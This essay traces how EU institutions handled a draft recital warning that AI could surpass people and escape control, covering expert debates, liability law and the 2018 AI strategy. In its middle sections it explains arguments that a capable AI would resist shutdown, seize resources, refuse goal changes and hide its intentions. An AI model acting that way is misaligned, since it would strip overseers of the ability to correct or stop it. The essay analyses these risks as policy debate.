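Draft Recital I rests on five claims: that AI could surpass people, that it could do so within a few decades, that people might then find it hard to control, that losing control might threaten their survival, and that preparing would help. The committee kept only the first claim and never explained why it dropped the others.

The committee had little expert advice on the matter. The main advice came from *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), a study it had commissioned from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France. She finished it in October 2016, three months before the committee voted. Some members may also have heard Olle Häggström, a Swedish professor of mathematical statistics who writes about the risks of technology. A poster titled *Artificial Intelligence* advertises a talk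 by him on 21 April, hosted by Max Andersson, the Green shadow rapporteur. The year was probably 2016, because the poster carries the subtitle of a book Häggström published that year. If so, the talk fell on the day of the committee's hearing on robots.

STOA did not hold a proper debate on the subject until 19 October 2017, eight months after Parliament adopted the resolution. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker opened it with a lecture on human progress, as Boucher and Lawrie (2017) report in *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* A panel of Häggström, the computer scientist Peter Bentley, the policy researcher Miles Brundage and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger then discussed AI. All four later set out their positions in essays for the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018), which was also published in Spanish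 as Bentley, Brundage and colleagues' *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (2018).

### Nevejans and the charge of science fiction

Nevejans agreed with the warning. She read Recital I as stressing that humanity must remain able to control its creations, a point she called "worth reiterating". Her reading was generous, since the drafters had said only that control might become difficult.

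She did think that fiction had shaped European attitudes. Nevejans traced the Western fear of robots to stories such as that of the Golem, and contrasted it with Japan, where the comic-book robot Astro Boy had given people a friendlier picture. She even advised against the term "smart robot", in case it frightened the public or disappointed buyers. But she also wrote that the fear was now "rooted in reality". Her evidence was that Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned about AI, and that the computer scientist Bill Joy had predicted that very capable robots would put humanity at risk of extinction. (She dated Joy's prediction to 2007, but that was a reprint of an essay from 2000.)

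A list of worried famous people isn't much of an argument, and her own argument is odd. She wrote that if robots became conscious, they would by extension become more powerful, faster and more intelligent than people, and natural selection might then wipe out the weaker species. She did not explain why consciousness would make robots more powerful, and a conscious machine might be quite feeble.

Her practical advice was better. She wanted the proposed EU robotics agency to identify fields of research that might endanger humanity, such as self-replicating robots, and the EU to regulate them, though perhaps not ban them. This would have filled a gap in Delvaux's draft, which contained the condition "if not prepared for" but almost no preparations.

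Nevejans made the charge of science fiction only against electronic personhood, whose supporters, she wrote, had "a fanciful vision of the robot" taken from novels and films. She argued that a company can be a person in law only because humans act for it. If a human also acted for the robot, the new status would be pointless, and if nobody did, a mere machine would have to take part in legal life by itself. She thought insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would do more for victims.

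The committee did nearly the opposite of what she had recommended. It kept electronic personhood, with the words "in the long run" added, and cut the passage about control.

Nevejans tried again in 2018, when the Commission was preparing its AI strategy. In her call for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018), she explained that she had written an open letter against paragraph 59(f) of the resolution, which proposes electronic persons. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) dates the letter to 5 April and counts 156 experts among the signatories.

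In the letter's best-known passage, the signatories blamed the proposal on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots" (The Irish Times, *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*). They also complained of a perception of robots "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements" (Euronews, 2018).

This was directed at a claim about liability, although out of context it sounds like a rejection of Recital P. According to the RENFORCE Blog (2018), a law blog at Utrecht University, the signatories regarded it as science fiction to assume that nobody could hold a human being liable for what a self-learning robot does. Someone could agree with them about that and still believe that AI might escape human control decades later, as Nevejans apparently did. She modelled her letter on one by Musk, whose warnings about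 AI she had cited with approval two years earlier.

Press reports exaggerated the dispute. TechSPARK wrote that Parliament wanted robots to have electronic personality, and Euronews wrote of "plans" to grant it. Parliament had only asked the Commission to consider the idea, along with several others.

### Could AI surpass people at all?

In his essay for STOA, Häggström argued for the first claim by assuming that the human mind is the work of a physical brain, with no soul or other magic. Evolution produced that brain, and it would be a strange coincidence if the result were the most intelligent possible arrangement of matter, so better arrangements probably exist. If a computer can simulate any physical process, as many computer scientists believe, then some program would be more intelligent than any person. Häggström admitted that nobody knew how hard such a program would be to find.

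Bentley thought that nobody would ever build a superintelligence. At the workshop he called it irrational even to consider the idea. In his essay he divides AI into the real kind, such as speech recognition and fraud detection, and the fictional kind that kills everyone, and he proposes three "laws" to explain why the second kind will stay fictional.

According to his first law, intelligence grows only in response to difficulty. A program that reads number plates for the police will never become cleverer at anything else, even if it can modify itself, unless somebody gives it harder problems and rewards it for solving them. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that an ordinary program might suddenly "wake up", but a weak one to Recital I, which does not say that AI would surpass people spontaneously. AI companies also spend enormous sums on giving their systems the harder problems that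 his law requires.

Bentley's second law is that each kind of problem needs its own structure. He relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no algorithm outperforms all others on all problems, and concluded that engineers would have to invent a new algorithm for each new task. But the theorem concerns performance averaged over every conceivable problem, including those with no pattern to find, so an algorithm could be better than people at everything people care about without contradicting it. Häggström replied more simply that the human brain is itself a general problem-solver, so general problem-solvers are evidently possible.

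Bentley also observed that no AI could use one method to process speech, drive a car, learn a complex video game and control a robot. That was fair in 2018 but is much less true now. In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed and colleagues at DeepMind trained a single neural network that could hold a conversation, caption images, play Atari video games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It did much of this only moderately well, so Bentley's point about the difficulty of general skill still partly holds.

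His third law is that intelligence requires exhaustive testing. An AI that sorts objects by colour and recognises ten colours can meet ten kinds of object. If it also sorts by a second feature with ten values, there are a hundred kinds. With a hundred such features there are 10 to the power of 100, and engineers would have to check that the AI handles them all. Testing would therefore slow progress more and more as AI improved.

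If very capable AI systems are impossible to test properly, that might limit how quickly people can build AI they have good reason to trust, but not how quickly they can build AI. Companies can release systems they have only partly tested, and nobody tests a human being on every possible situation either. This problem would therefore strengthen the case for the concern about control in Recital I.

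The philosopher Luciano Floridi shared Bentley's scepticism. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he called true AI "utterly implausible" and compared believers in ultra-intelligent machines to people who imagine monsters in a dark room. But "implausible" is weaker than Bentley's "never", and Parliament needed only a possibility to justify Recital P, so the committee's position on this claim was defensible.

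### Would people stay in control?

In a June 2017 abstract, *Should Apocalyptic AI Scenarios Be Taken Seriously?*, Häggström asked whether people can take it for granted that they will remain in control once they are no longer the most intelligent creatures on the planet.

In the STOA essay, he answers with a two-part theory that he credits to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and to Nick Bostrom. One part, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, because intelligence is only the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. A superintelligent AI could therefore have a goal that seems stupid to people. The usual example is a machine in a paperclip factory whose engineers have told it to make as many paperclips as possible.

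The second part is the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which some intermediate steps are useful for nearly every goal. A machine makes no paperclips while it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable paperclip-maker would resist being switched off, even if nobody had programmed it to value its own survival. For similar reasons, it would try to acquire resources and improve its own software. It would also refuse to change its goal to, for example, caring for ecosystems, because it would judge the change by how many paperclips would result. If people were likely to object to any of this, it would have reason to hide its intentions until they could no longer stop it.

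This argument supplies the step missing from Recital P and only asserted in Recital I. It explains that AI might become harder to control as it becomes more capable because a more capable machine would be better at all of these things. It also doesn't assume that the machine is malicious or conscious, which makes it considerably stronger than the argument Nevejans had given the committee.

Pinker, unimpressed, told the workshop that a machine given the goal of surviving might well destroy people to achieve it, so people should not build such stupid systems. Häggström was disappointed, because he had explained a few minutes earlier that the machine would adopt this goal without anyone giving it. He seems to be right that Pinker missed the point. Pinker's advice also assumes that people can recognise a dangerous system in advance and will then choose not to build it. When Pinker suggested that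 only a madman would build swarms of killer robots, Häggström answered that large, well-organised teams had been building weapons of mass destruction for over seventy years.

Bentley objected instead that people would shape AI to suit them, as they have shaped crops and pets, and that cats and dogs do not plot to kill people. This comparison is reassuring only if humans keep the control over AI that they have over pets. Häggström preferred to compare humans to chimpanzees, whose fate depends more on what humans decide than on what chimpanzees do.

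A better criticism than either of these is that the theory describes a machine that pursues one fixed goal indefinitely and plans far ahead. An AI might instead have conflicting aims, or do what it is asked and then stop. Häggström himself wrote that the theory lacks the certainty of a mathematical theorem and is open to revision. So the argument makes loss of control plausible but doesn't show that it is likely.

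Brundage took roughly this view. He thought it improbable that the AI of 2018 would evade shutdown, and saw no contradiction in a highly intelligent machine that works for human welfare without resisting. But he called solving the control problem an essential condition for the large benefits he hoped for, including faster science, AI that monitors arms control treaties, and a society in which nobody has to work. He said explicitly that he was assuming the control problem was solved in order to describe these benefits.

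Some experts have since gone further. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, told members of Parliament, "We are on a trajectory towards a loss of control", according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to AI development, so it has an interest in publicising such quotations.

### Survival, and whether preparing helps

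Losing control of an AI need not be fatal, since people might recover or the AI might be indifferent to them and do little harm. Häggström fears the worst because, he argues, human values are fragile, so a superintelligent machine with almost the right goal might still cause a catastrophe. The paperclip-maker, for example, uses up the planet without malice because its goal leaves out the other things people value.

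Bentley replied that there was no evidence a superintelligent AI would want to hurt people. That is true, but such evidence could hardly exist before the AI does, and Häggström's argument does not require the AI to want to hurt anyone. This is still the most speculative of the five claims, and the drafters were right to qualify it with "perhaps".

Metzinger ended his essay with a principle from a policy paper he had co-written, that expensive precautions are worthwhile even against improbable risks if enough is at stake. In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar granted that the threat was not zero, but argued that it was rational to expect a solution to the problem of unfriendly superintelligence, and that fear of "very improbable negative outcomes" should not delay the benefits of AI.

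Agar and the drafters disagree less than they seem to. Problems of this kind get solved because people work on them, so Agar's optimism depends on somebody making the preparations that Recital I called for. Häggström did not expect superintelligence soon, but he thought the work should start at once because the research needed to give an AI the right goals might take decades.

Metzinger's fifteen recommendations were the most detailed proposals for preparation that anyone put before Parliament. He feared that AI research would move to wherever safety standards were lowest, and wanted the EU to draw up a charter on AI immediately, as a first step towards a global one. He also asked when it would be rational to give up a line of research, such as work leading to AI that improves itself explosively and does not reliably share human values. He cited as a precedent the researchers who had voluntarily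 paused experiments aimed at making flu viruses more transmissible. He gave superintelligence less space than autonomous weapons, unemployment, manipulation, and the possibility that people might create machines that suffer.

The sceptics thought that talk of extinction was itself harmful. Bentley feared a familiar cycle in which exaggerated claims attract investment and regulation, the technology disappoints, and research collapses. He also warned that such talk distracted people from the safety of driverless cars and might therefore lead to deaths. Pinker worried that the public, who already had nuclear war and climate change to think about, might give up on the future if they were told of another threat.

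Häggström (2017), in *The AI meeting in Brussels last week*, thought that the event had "turned out OK", but he disagreed with Pinker's case for silence. In the STOA essay he considered two possibilities. If the risk is imaginary, there is no need to discuss it, regardless of public morale. If it is real, keeping quiet means ignoring something that might kill everybody. If nobody knows which is true, people have to discuss the risk to find out.

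This is convincing about whether to discuss the risk, but less convincing about how to discuss it. Häggström later conceded part of the point in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI* (2024), where he accepted that a gloomy message can make people stop trying. He thought this mattered most for whether companies and countries can agree not to build a dangerous AI, because those who expect their rivals to go ahead have less reason to hold back.

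Three of the four STOA essays treat the long-term risk as worth serious attention, and only Bentley's dismisses it, but the collection's foreword and endorsement gave the impression that the experts were not worried. María Teresa Giménez Barbat, the Spanish Liberal member who had asked for the workshop, sided with Bentley in her foreword and advised against legislating for problems that do not exist. In his endorsement, quoted by Boucher (2018) in *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*, Pinker called many hopes and fears about AI "barely grounded in reality".

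### "A few decades" or "in the long-term"?

Some survey evidence supported the drafters' timescale of "a few decades". Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had asked several groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a harder test. They repeated the question on a larger scale in 2023.

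| Survey | Who answered | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 29 of the 100 most cited AI researchers | 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 authors from two leading conferences | about 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading conferences and journals | 2047 |

The dates from the first two surveys are 34 and 45 years after the draft, so "a few decades" was a fair summary of what researchers expected, or perhaps slightly early. The drafters also wrote "could", which requires much less than an even chance. Researchers in the 2016 survey gave a 10% chance of reaching the same point within nine years.

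These numbers are open to some doubt. Most of the people invited did not reply, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to. The answers also depended heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2016 about machines taking over all occupations, instead of all tasks, the even-chance date moved from 45 years away to 122, although the two events are nearly the same. This 77-year difference suggests that the respondents had no firm view of the timing.

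Bentley's other reason for dismissing the 2016 survey was that experts are bad at such predictions. He cited Claude Shannon, one of the founders of computing, who predicted in 1961 that something close to the robots of science fiction would emerge from the laboratory within ten or fifteen years. Bentley concluded that the new forecasts would turn out just as wrong. But forecasts can be too late as well as too early, and Häggström concluded more cautiously that superintelligence might arrive within decades, within centuries or never. He warned against assuming that an uncertain date must be a distant one.

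Parliament's own staff leaned towards the distant date. *Why artificial intelligence matters* (Boucher, 2019), a briefing from STOA's secretariat, used self-replicating robots as its example of AI with extreme implications for humanity. It placed them "centuries from now" and called them "a speculated and unlikely future".

Ten years after the draft, "a few decades" looks like the better guess. In July 2025 AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by solving five of its six problems. AI systems did much worse at ordinary work. That October Mazeika and colleagues, in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.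 The failures included corrupt or empty files, incomplete work and poor-quality work.

Both results are more than a year old, and AI has improved since then, but its abilities are still uneven. It is better than nearly everyone at some very difficult tasks and worse than a competent employee at others. Whether it has surpassed "human intellectual capacity" depends on how the phrase is defined, but by any demanding definition it has not.

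The people building AI expect it to gain the remaining human abilities soon. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, spoke in 2025 of AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities arriving around 2030. He runs a company that sells AI, and he may be as wrong as Shannon was. But "a few decades" would be too early only if his forecast were off by more than 25 years.

Parliament's replacement, "in the long-term", gives no date, so it cannot be wrong in the same way. But it seemed to place AI that surpasses people beyond the 10 to 15 years for which the Commission was to plan, and that could be wrong. If Hassabis is right, such AI will arrive within that period, which ends in 2032 at the latest.

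## The Commission's 2017 reply and its 2018 AI strategy

The Commission could have dealt with everything Parliament asked for in February 2017 without taking a view on whether AI would ever surpass human intelligence, because the requests would be just as useful either way. Parliament wanted a directive on civil liability, common definitions of robots and autonomous systems, criteria for a register of advanced robots, and more money for research. It wanted the register partly so that people could find out which compensation fund covered a robot and how much it would pay. It also asked the Commission to consider setting up an EU agency.

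The definitions would probably have excluded the machines of Recital P. The European Parliament wanted a "smart robot" to have "at least a minor physical support", meaning some sort of body, and made the ability to learn optional. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its way around furniture might qualify, but a superintelligence running in a data centre probably would not, unless the data centre counted as its physical support.

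Only paragraph 7, on research into long-term risks, remains. If the Commission acknowledged that AI might surpass people, it most likely did so in its answer to that paragraph.

### The first reactions

Roberto Viola, who ran the Commission's department for digital policy, responded before Parliament voted, in a speech at a European Parliament seminar soon after the Legal Affairs Committee had presented its report. His introduction to the speech, Digital Single Market's *The future of robotics and artificial intelligence in Europe* (2017), calls it the Commission's "first reaction". He thought the report was timely and raised important questions.

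Computable, a Dutch-language IT magazine, covered what seems to have been the same seminar. It reported that the important subjects for European rules were jobs, liability, security, privacy, data ownership and technical standards, a list that did not include machines that surpass people. Viola said that the Commission would take the first steps towards legislation within a year, although member states would decide many of the rules themselves.

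The Commission next commented in the plenary debate on 15 February, the day before the vote. Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, stood in for Věra Jourová, the commissioner for justice. His speech appears in the European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok* (2017), the Hungarian edition of the transcript, which leaves speeches untranslated.

Moedas thanked Delvaux for a "crucial report" but did not commit to a directive, her main request. He pointed out that EU laws on machinery, product safety and data protection already applied to robots, and said the Commission was looking at whether to adjust them. It was also consulting companies and others about who should be liable for autonomous systems, and it wanted more testing, including cross-border routes for automated cars. He said Parliament's proposals needed wider consultation and more analysis before the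 Commission could draw conclusions, "including on the possible legislative needs".

He did not mention Recital P, but he came close to contradicting it when he tried to reassure members about jobs. He said robots would free people for creative and social activities "where robots cannot and will never replace us". Both statements could be true, because people might still prefer a human nurse to a machine that was more intelligent than the nurse. But "never" was a bold claim, since he had just agreed with Delvaux that nobody could imagine future technologies.

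Moedas partly accepted paragraph 7, agreeing that the EU had to invest more in understanding AI, including its effects on society and the economy and its consequences for the rule of law, fundamental rights and democracy. Some of these effects might be long-term, but his list did not include the risks of much more capable AI.

Early speakers in the debate gave him little reason to. Delvaux's opening speech covered liability, data, ethics and work, and she insisted that robots were not science fiction because all sorts were already on the market. Kaja Kallas, who had tried to delete the recital in committee, said that people who think about robots in terms of *Star Wars* and *Terminator* "get it wrong". Dita Charanzová, a Czech Liberal who had written the internal market committee's opinion, objected to "the fears raised in the report" and wanted legislators to keep their vision "closer to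 the ground".

Ádám Kósa, a Hungarian member who had written the employment committee's opinion, was the most futuristic of these speakers. He asked what would happen when artificial or genetic enhancement produced people with superhuman abilities. The debate therefore touched on the possibility that enhanced people, rather than machines, might surpass ordinary humans.

The Commission then owed Parliament a formal answer. Computable gave the deadline as three months, which matches an agreement between the two institutions on how to handle such requests. Parltrack lists the answer only by its number, SP(2017)310, which doesn't show whether the Commission accepted or refused each request, or whether it mentioned Recital P or long-term risk. The Commission did not propose a directive that year or the next, so in practice it had postponed the main request, as Moedas had suggested it would.

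### What happened to the liability law

Follow-up to the liability request lasted nearly a decade. In its 2018 strategy, the Commission promised that by mid-2019 it would publish a report on gaps in the liability and safety rules and guidance on applying the Product Liability Directive. This 1985 law makes producers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they were not careless. The Commission also asked a group of experts to study the problem.

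*Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments' regarding liability* reported that those experts considered it unnecessary to give robots legal personality. Agence Europe, which published the article, expected the Commission to "turn a deaf ear" to Parliament on this. Parliament itself soon gave up the idea, and its October 2020 resolution on liability for AI stated that AI systems have no legal personality. The rapporteur, Axel Voss, had proposed in 2016 to cut the warning from Recital I and keep the forecast.

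In September 2022, more than five years after the original request, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove their case. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty of care, a court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach had caused the AI system's behavior, unless the company proved otherwise. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

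However, the claimant still had to show that somebody was at fault. Parliament had worried most in 2017 about a self-learning robot doing harm that nobody could have foreseen. In that case there might be no fault to show, and the proposed directive would have been of little use. The Commission left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a review planned for five years after the directive took effect.

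Voss became rapporteur for this proposal too. Euronews reported that on 3 February 2025 he opened a consultation on whether the directive was needed and how far it should go, with answers due by 17 March. But on 11 February the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement.

Parliament got part of what it wanted through a different law, the Product Liability Directive, which the EU revised in 2024 to treat software, including AI, as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must now consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold. The directive still imposes strict liability, one of the two approaches that Parliament had asked the Commission to compare. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

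Even much quicker success on liability law would have done little about the danger in Draft Recital I. The prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to be careful, but once the damages are enough to bankrupt it, a larger disaster costs it no more than a smaller one. And if people lost control of an AI to the point that their survival was in doubt, there might be no court for the victims to go to. Liability law is sensible for accidents such as a driverless car hitting a cyclist, but preparing for superintelligence would need rules that apply before the harm occurs.

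### The strategy of April 2018

The European Commission published its AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018. The strategy is a communication, a policy paper in which the Commission explains what it intends to do. It devotes half a sentence to Parliament's resolution, acknowledging its "wide-ranging recommendations on civil law rules on robotics". The other half refers to an opinion from the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and other groups.

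National governments seem to have influenced the strategy more. In October 2017 their leaders called for "a sense of urgency" about trends such as AI and invited the Commission to propose a European approach. On 10 April 2018, 24 member states and Norway agreed to work together on AI. The Commission called this agreement a "strong political endorsement" and built on it throughout the strategy.

The strategy aims to increase investment in AI and its use across the economy, prepare people for changes in work and education, and provide an ethical and legal framework. The first aim takes up about six of the 19 pages, and the other two about three each.

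The emphasis on money came from a comparison with other continents. The Commission cited McKinsey estimates that private investment in AI in 2016 was €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. It planned to raise its own spending by around 70%, to about €1.5 billion over three years, and wanted total public and private investment in the EU to exceed €20 billion by the end of 2020.

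Set beside the resolution, the strategy gives Parliament some of what it had asked for, often in a weaker form:

| Parliament's request, 2017 | The Commission's strategy, 2018 |
|---|---|
| A directive on civil liability | Guidance and a report by mid-2019 |
| Common definitions of smart robots and related systems | A definition of AI |
| Criteria for a register of advanced robots | Nothing |
| Consideration of an EU agency | No agency, but a forum called the European AI Alliance |
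| Closer monitoring of job trends | Detailed analysis of changes in the labour market |
| Research into possible long-term risks | More research money, but not for this subject |
| Consideration of electronic personhood | Nothing |

The Commission's definition of AI is broader than Parliament's definition of a smart robot. It covers systems that "display intelligent behaviour" by analysing their environment and acting, with some autonomy, "to achieve specific goals", and it expressly includes systems that consist only of software. It would therefore cover a superintelligence in a data centre, which Parliament's definition would not.

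But the definition would also cover a spam filter, one of the Commission's own examples. It includes no measure of how capable a system is or how many kinds of task it can do, so policymakers could not use it to single out systems that might surpass people. That omission was reasonable in a short introduction to the subject, but it mattered more because the rest of the document did not draw the distinction either.

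The Commission's brief list of risks covered safety and liability, criminal use and attacks, and bias and discrimination. Elsewhere, the Commission mentioned the effects of automation on workers. People could already observe all of these problems in 2018. The Commission wrote that "the stakes could not be higher", but the sentences that followed were about global competition and the need for a European framework. It warned most forcefully that without more investment the EU would lose its researchers and end up buying AI developed outside the EU.

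### What the strategy contains instead of the recital

The strategy does not contain the terms "surpass", "superintelligence", "general intelligence", "existential" or "loss of control". It uses "long term" once, where the Commission calls trust "essential in the long term for both people and companies". Even the resolution used more of this vocabulary.

A few passages come close to the subject. In a box explaining deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, the European Commission noted that trained systems can sometimes classify objects "with accuracies that exceed those of humans". It presented this as an improvement in the technology and did not discuss what would follow if AI surpassed people in other abilities.

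In another passage, the Commission noted that advanced robots and connected products "may act in ways that were not envisaged" when they first went into operation. It asked whether the rules on safety and liability needed an update, but did not ask, as someone worried about control might have, whether people could correct or stop such a machine. It also wanted consumers to know how to reach a human and how to have an automated decision checked or corrected. This would help someone whose loan application a computer has turned down, but only if the human they reach is still in charge.

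The strategy's most direct link to long-term risk is in a footnote. The Commission wanted its future ethics guidelines to "take inspiration from other similar efforts", and the footnote gives the Asilomar principles as one example. Under those principles, people should plan for catastrophic or existential risks from AI in proportion to their expected impact, and AI systems able to improve themselves rapidly should be subject to strict safety and control measures. This is considerably stronger than Recital P, but the Commission gave only the principles' name and web address, so a reader would have had to follow the reference to learn what they contain.

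The Commission also promised to benchmark the capabilities of AI systems to give "a realistic understanding of where the technology stands". Regular tests of this kind are one way to find out whether AI is catching up with people, and how quickly. The Commission intended them to measure what AI could do at the time and did not say what it would do if the results improved faster than expected.

In December 2018 the Commission followed the strategy with a Coordinated Plan on AI, prepared with the member states. The strategy had already said that the plan should get the most out of European and national investment, encourage cooperation, share good practice, and make sure that the EU could compete globally. Governments were also to discuss how to prepare Europeans for AI and how to handle legal and ethical questions. This brief did not require anyone to consider long-term risk, though it did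 not rule the subject out.

### Two advisory texts

The Commission had received advice that did mention superintelligence. The European Economic and Social Committee adopted its opinion on AI on 31 May 2017, three and a half months after Parliament's vote. The rapporteur was Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the committee's Workers' Group. The committee listed superintelligence among eleven areas in which AI raised concerns for society, alongside more familiar ones such as privacy, work and warfare. It referred to Hawking's fears and to experts who wanted a kill switch for systems that get out of control.

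The committee answered with a "human-in-command" approach, under which machines remain machines and people keep control over them at all times. This resembles paragraph 3 of Parliament's resolution, but the committee also mentioned the fear that AI might get out of control, which Parliament had cut from its own text. The approach was more of a goal than a method, because the committee did not explain how people would stay in command of a machine much more intelligent than they were.

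Robohub's *Livestream* (2017), a notice of the debate, predicted conflicting views "especially on the question of legal personality for robots", and the members did not expect to argue about superintelligence. The committee firmly opposed legal personality, partly because manufacturers might become less careful if the robot bore the responsibility.

The other text came from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission. Its statement on AI, robotics and "autonomous" systems appeared on 9 March 2018, less than seven weeks before the strategy. The quotation marks around "autonomous" reflect one of the group's main arguments, that autonomy in the moral sense belongs only to human beings and that applying the word to machines, however advanced, is misleading.

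From this the group derived a principle of meaningful human control, under which people, not computers, should ultimately remain in control and so bear moral responsibility. This argument about who ought to be in charge doesn't settle whether people would be able to stay in charge, which was Häggström and Bostrom's concern, because a machine doesn't need moral autonomy to resist being switched off.

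The Commission cited both texts in its strategy, so it must have had some warning that people were worried about superintelligence, even if it didn't read every page closely.

### Why the Commission left it out

The Commission never explained why its strategy does not discuss AI that surpasses people. Recital P made no request, so an official checking which parts of the resolution needed an answer could have skipped it. This explains only part of the omission, because paragraph 7 did make a request. The strategy's research plans for the years after 2020 cover AI that people can understand, machine learning that needs no labelled examples, and systems that use less energy and data. Research on AI that people can understand could help them control very capable machines, but the Commission justified it as a way to reduce bias and error.

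The controversy over electronic personhood is a less convincing explanation. Personhood had given the resolution a reputation for science fiction, and officials might have wanted to avoid anything connected with it. The strategy also omits personhood. The open letter that Nevejans organised against personhood appeared only 20 days before the strategy, which was late to change such a document, though the controversy was older than the letter. The Economic and Social Committee had already rejected personhood and discussed superintelligence in the same opinion, so avoiding both for the same reason would have been more cautious than necessary.

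There is somewhat better evidence that people in the Commission did not believe superintelligence was possible, or did not think it worth their time. Moedas had said that robots would "never" replace people in some activities. The strategy begins by saying that AI "is not science fiction", meaning that people were already using it to organise their working day and choose songs. The Commission later complained in the strategy that many debates about AI relied on "opinions, hearsay and assumptions". It did not specify which debates, and may have had in mind the widely differing forecasts of job losses that Moedas had mentioned in Parliament. But arguments about superintelligence also relied heavily on assumptions in 2018, so the Commission's criticism would probably have extended to them.

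The best-supported explanation is that the Commission was mainly trying to make Europe competitive. In *Robotics will be a key driver of economic growth*, Viola (2017) argued that Europe was a world leader in AI and robotics but needed investment to remain one. A year later, in *The European Communication on AI has laid out an ambitious plan*, Viola (2018) summed up the strategy as a plan to put Europe "at the forefront of future AI". Neither remark is about Recital P, but together with the budget figures they show that the officials responsible saw the strategy as a way to make Europe competitive.

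Wanting to compete in AI is compatible with worrying about its long-term risks. If the Commission believed AI would be as important as the steam engine or electricity, as it wrote, it had more reason to ask where the technology might lead. But the strategy was meant to persuade governments and companies to spend €20 billion on AI, which made it an awkward place to say that AI might one day be hard to control.

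The Commission wanted a draft of the ethics guidelines by the end of 2018. It said they should address the future of work, fairness, safety, security, social inclusion and the transparency of algorithms. The list did not mention long-term risk, but "safety" was broad enough for the experts who wrote the guidelines to include it.

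## The ethics guidelines of 2019

The Commission asked outside experts to write its ethics guidelines. It published a call for experts in March 2018 and in June appointed 52 of them to the High-Level Expert Group on AI. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, describes the process in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission wanted a balance of gender, age and geographic origin. The members it chose came from 28 countries, and 44% were women. It asked the group to write ethics guidelines for anyone who builds or uses AI, and policy recommendations for the EU and its member states.

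### Who sat on the group

Companies had the most seats in the group. Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who had written one of the 2018 essays for STOA, was a member and described the group in slides for a panel at the European Parliament. Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and complained that only four of the 52 were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, an article on the website of the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, counted lobbying associations with the companies and got 26, half the group. The three extra members must have come from Metzinger's other two categories, so his figure for civil society is probably slightly too high.

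Klöver and Fanta also pointed out that the software company SAP had three links to the group. An SAP employee and the head of Digitaleurope, a lobbying association for the technology industry, were members, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä of Finland, sat on SAP's supervisory board.

At least two members besides Metzinger had shown an interest in very advanced AI. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, had co-founded both CSER and the Future of Life Institute. Catelijne Muller had written the Economic and Social Committee's 2017 opinion, which listed superintelligence among its concerns. Another member, Luciano Floridi, was more skeptical and had called true AI "utterly implausible".

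Floridi had a lot of influence on the text. The members began with the European Group on Ethics' statement, which a representative presented at their first meeting. But they took the ethical principles in their draft from AI4People, a project whose main paper has Floridi as its first author. These principles filled much of the draft's first chapter, which also contained the passage on long-term risk.

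### The draft of December 2018

The group (AI HLEG) published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. The first chapter ends with five "critical concerns". Four were already practical matters in 2018: identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, governments that score their citizens, and autonomous weapons. The fifth is headed "Potential longer-term concerns".

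Under that heading, the group argued that current AI works only in particular domains and needs experts to specify its targets. Over a longer period, however, other dangers might arise whose probability "may from today's perspective be very low" but whose harm could be very high. The group therefore wanted people to keep these dangers in mind and to "invest resources" in reducing the uncertainty about them. Metzinger's STOA essay contains much the same principle. The argument also revived the request for research into long-term risks that Parliament had made in paragraph 7 and the Commission had left out of its strategy.

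The draft gives three examples, each explained in a footnote. Only one is about losing control of a very capable machine. Artificial consciousness is included mainly because conscious machines might suffer, possibly in large numbers, and might need rights. According to the footnote, laboratories in France, the USA and Japan were already trying to build them. Artificial moral agents, which would make their own moral judgments and act on them, might make it harder to hold humans responsible for what happens.

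The remaining example is "Unsupervised Recursively Self-Improving Artificial General Intelligence", an AI that develops a more powerful successor, which may develop another, with nobody supervising the process. According to the footnote, such an AI might "lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had built those values in carefully, because nothing would guarantee that the values survived each round of improvement.

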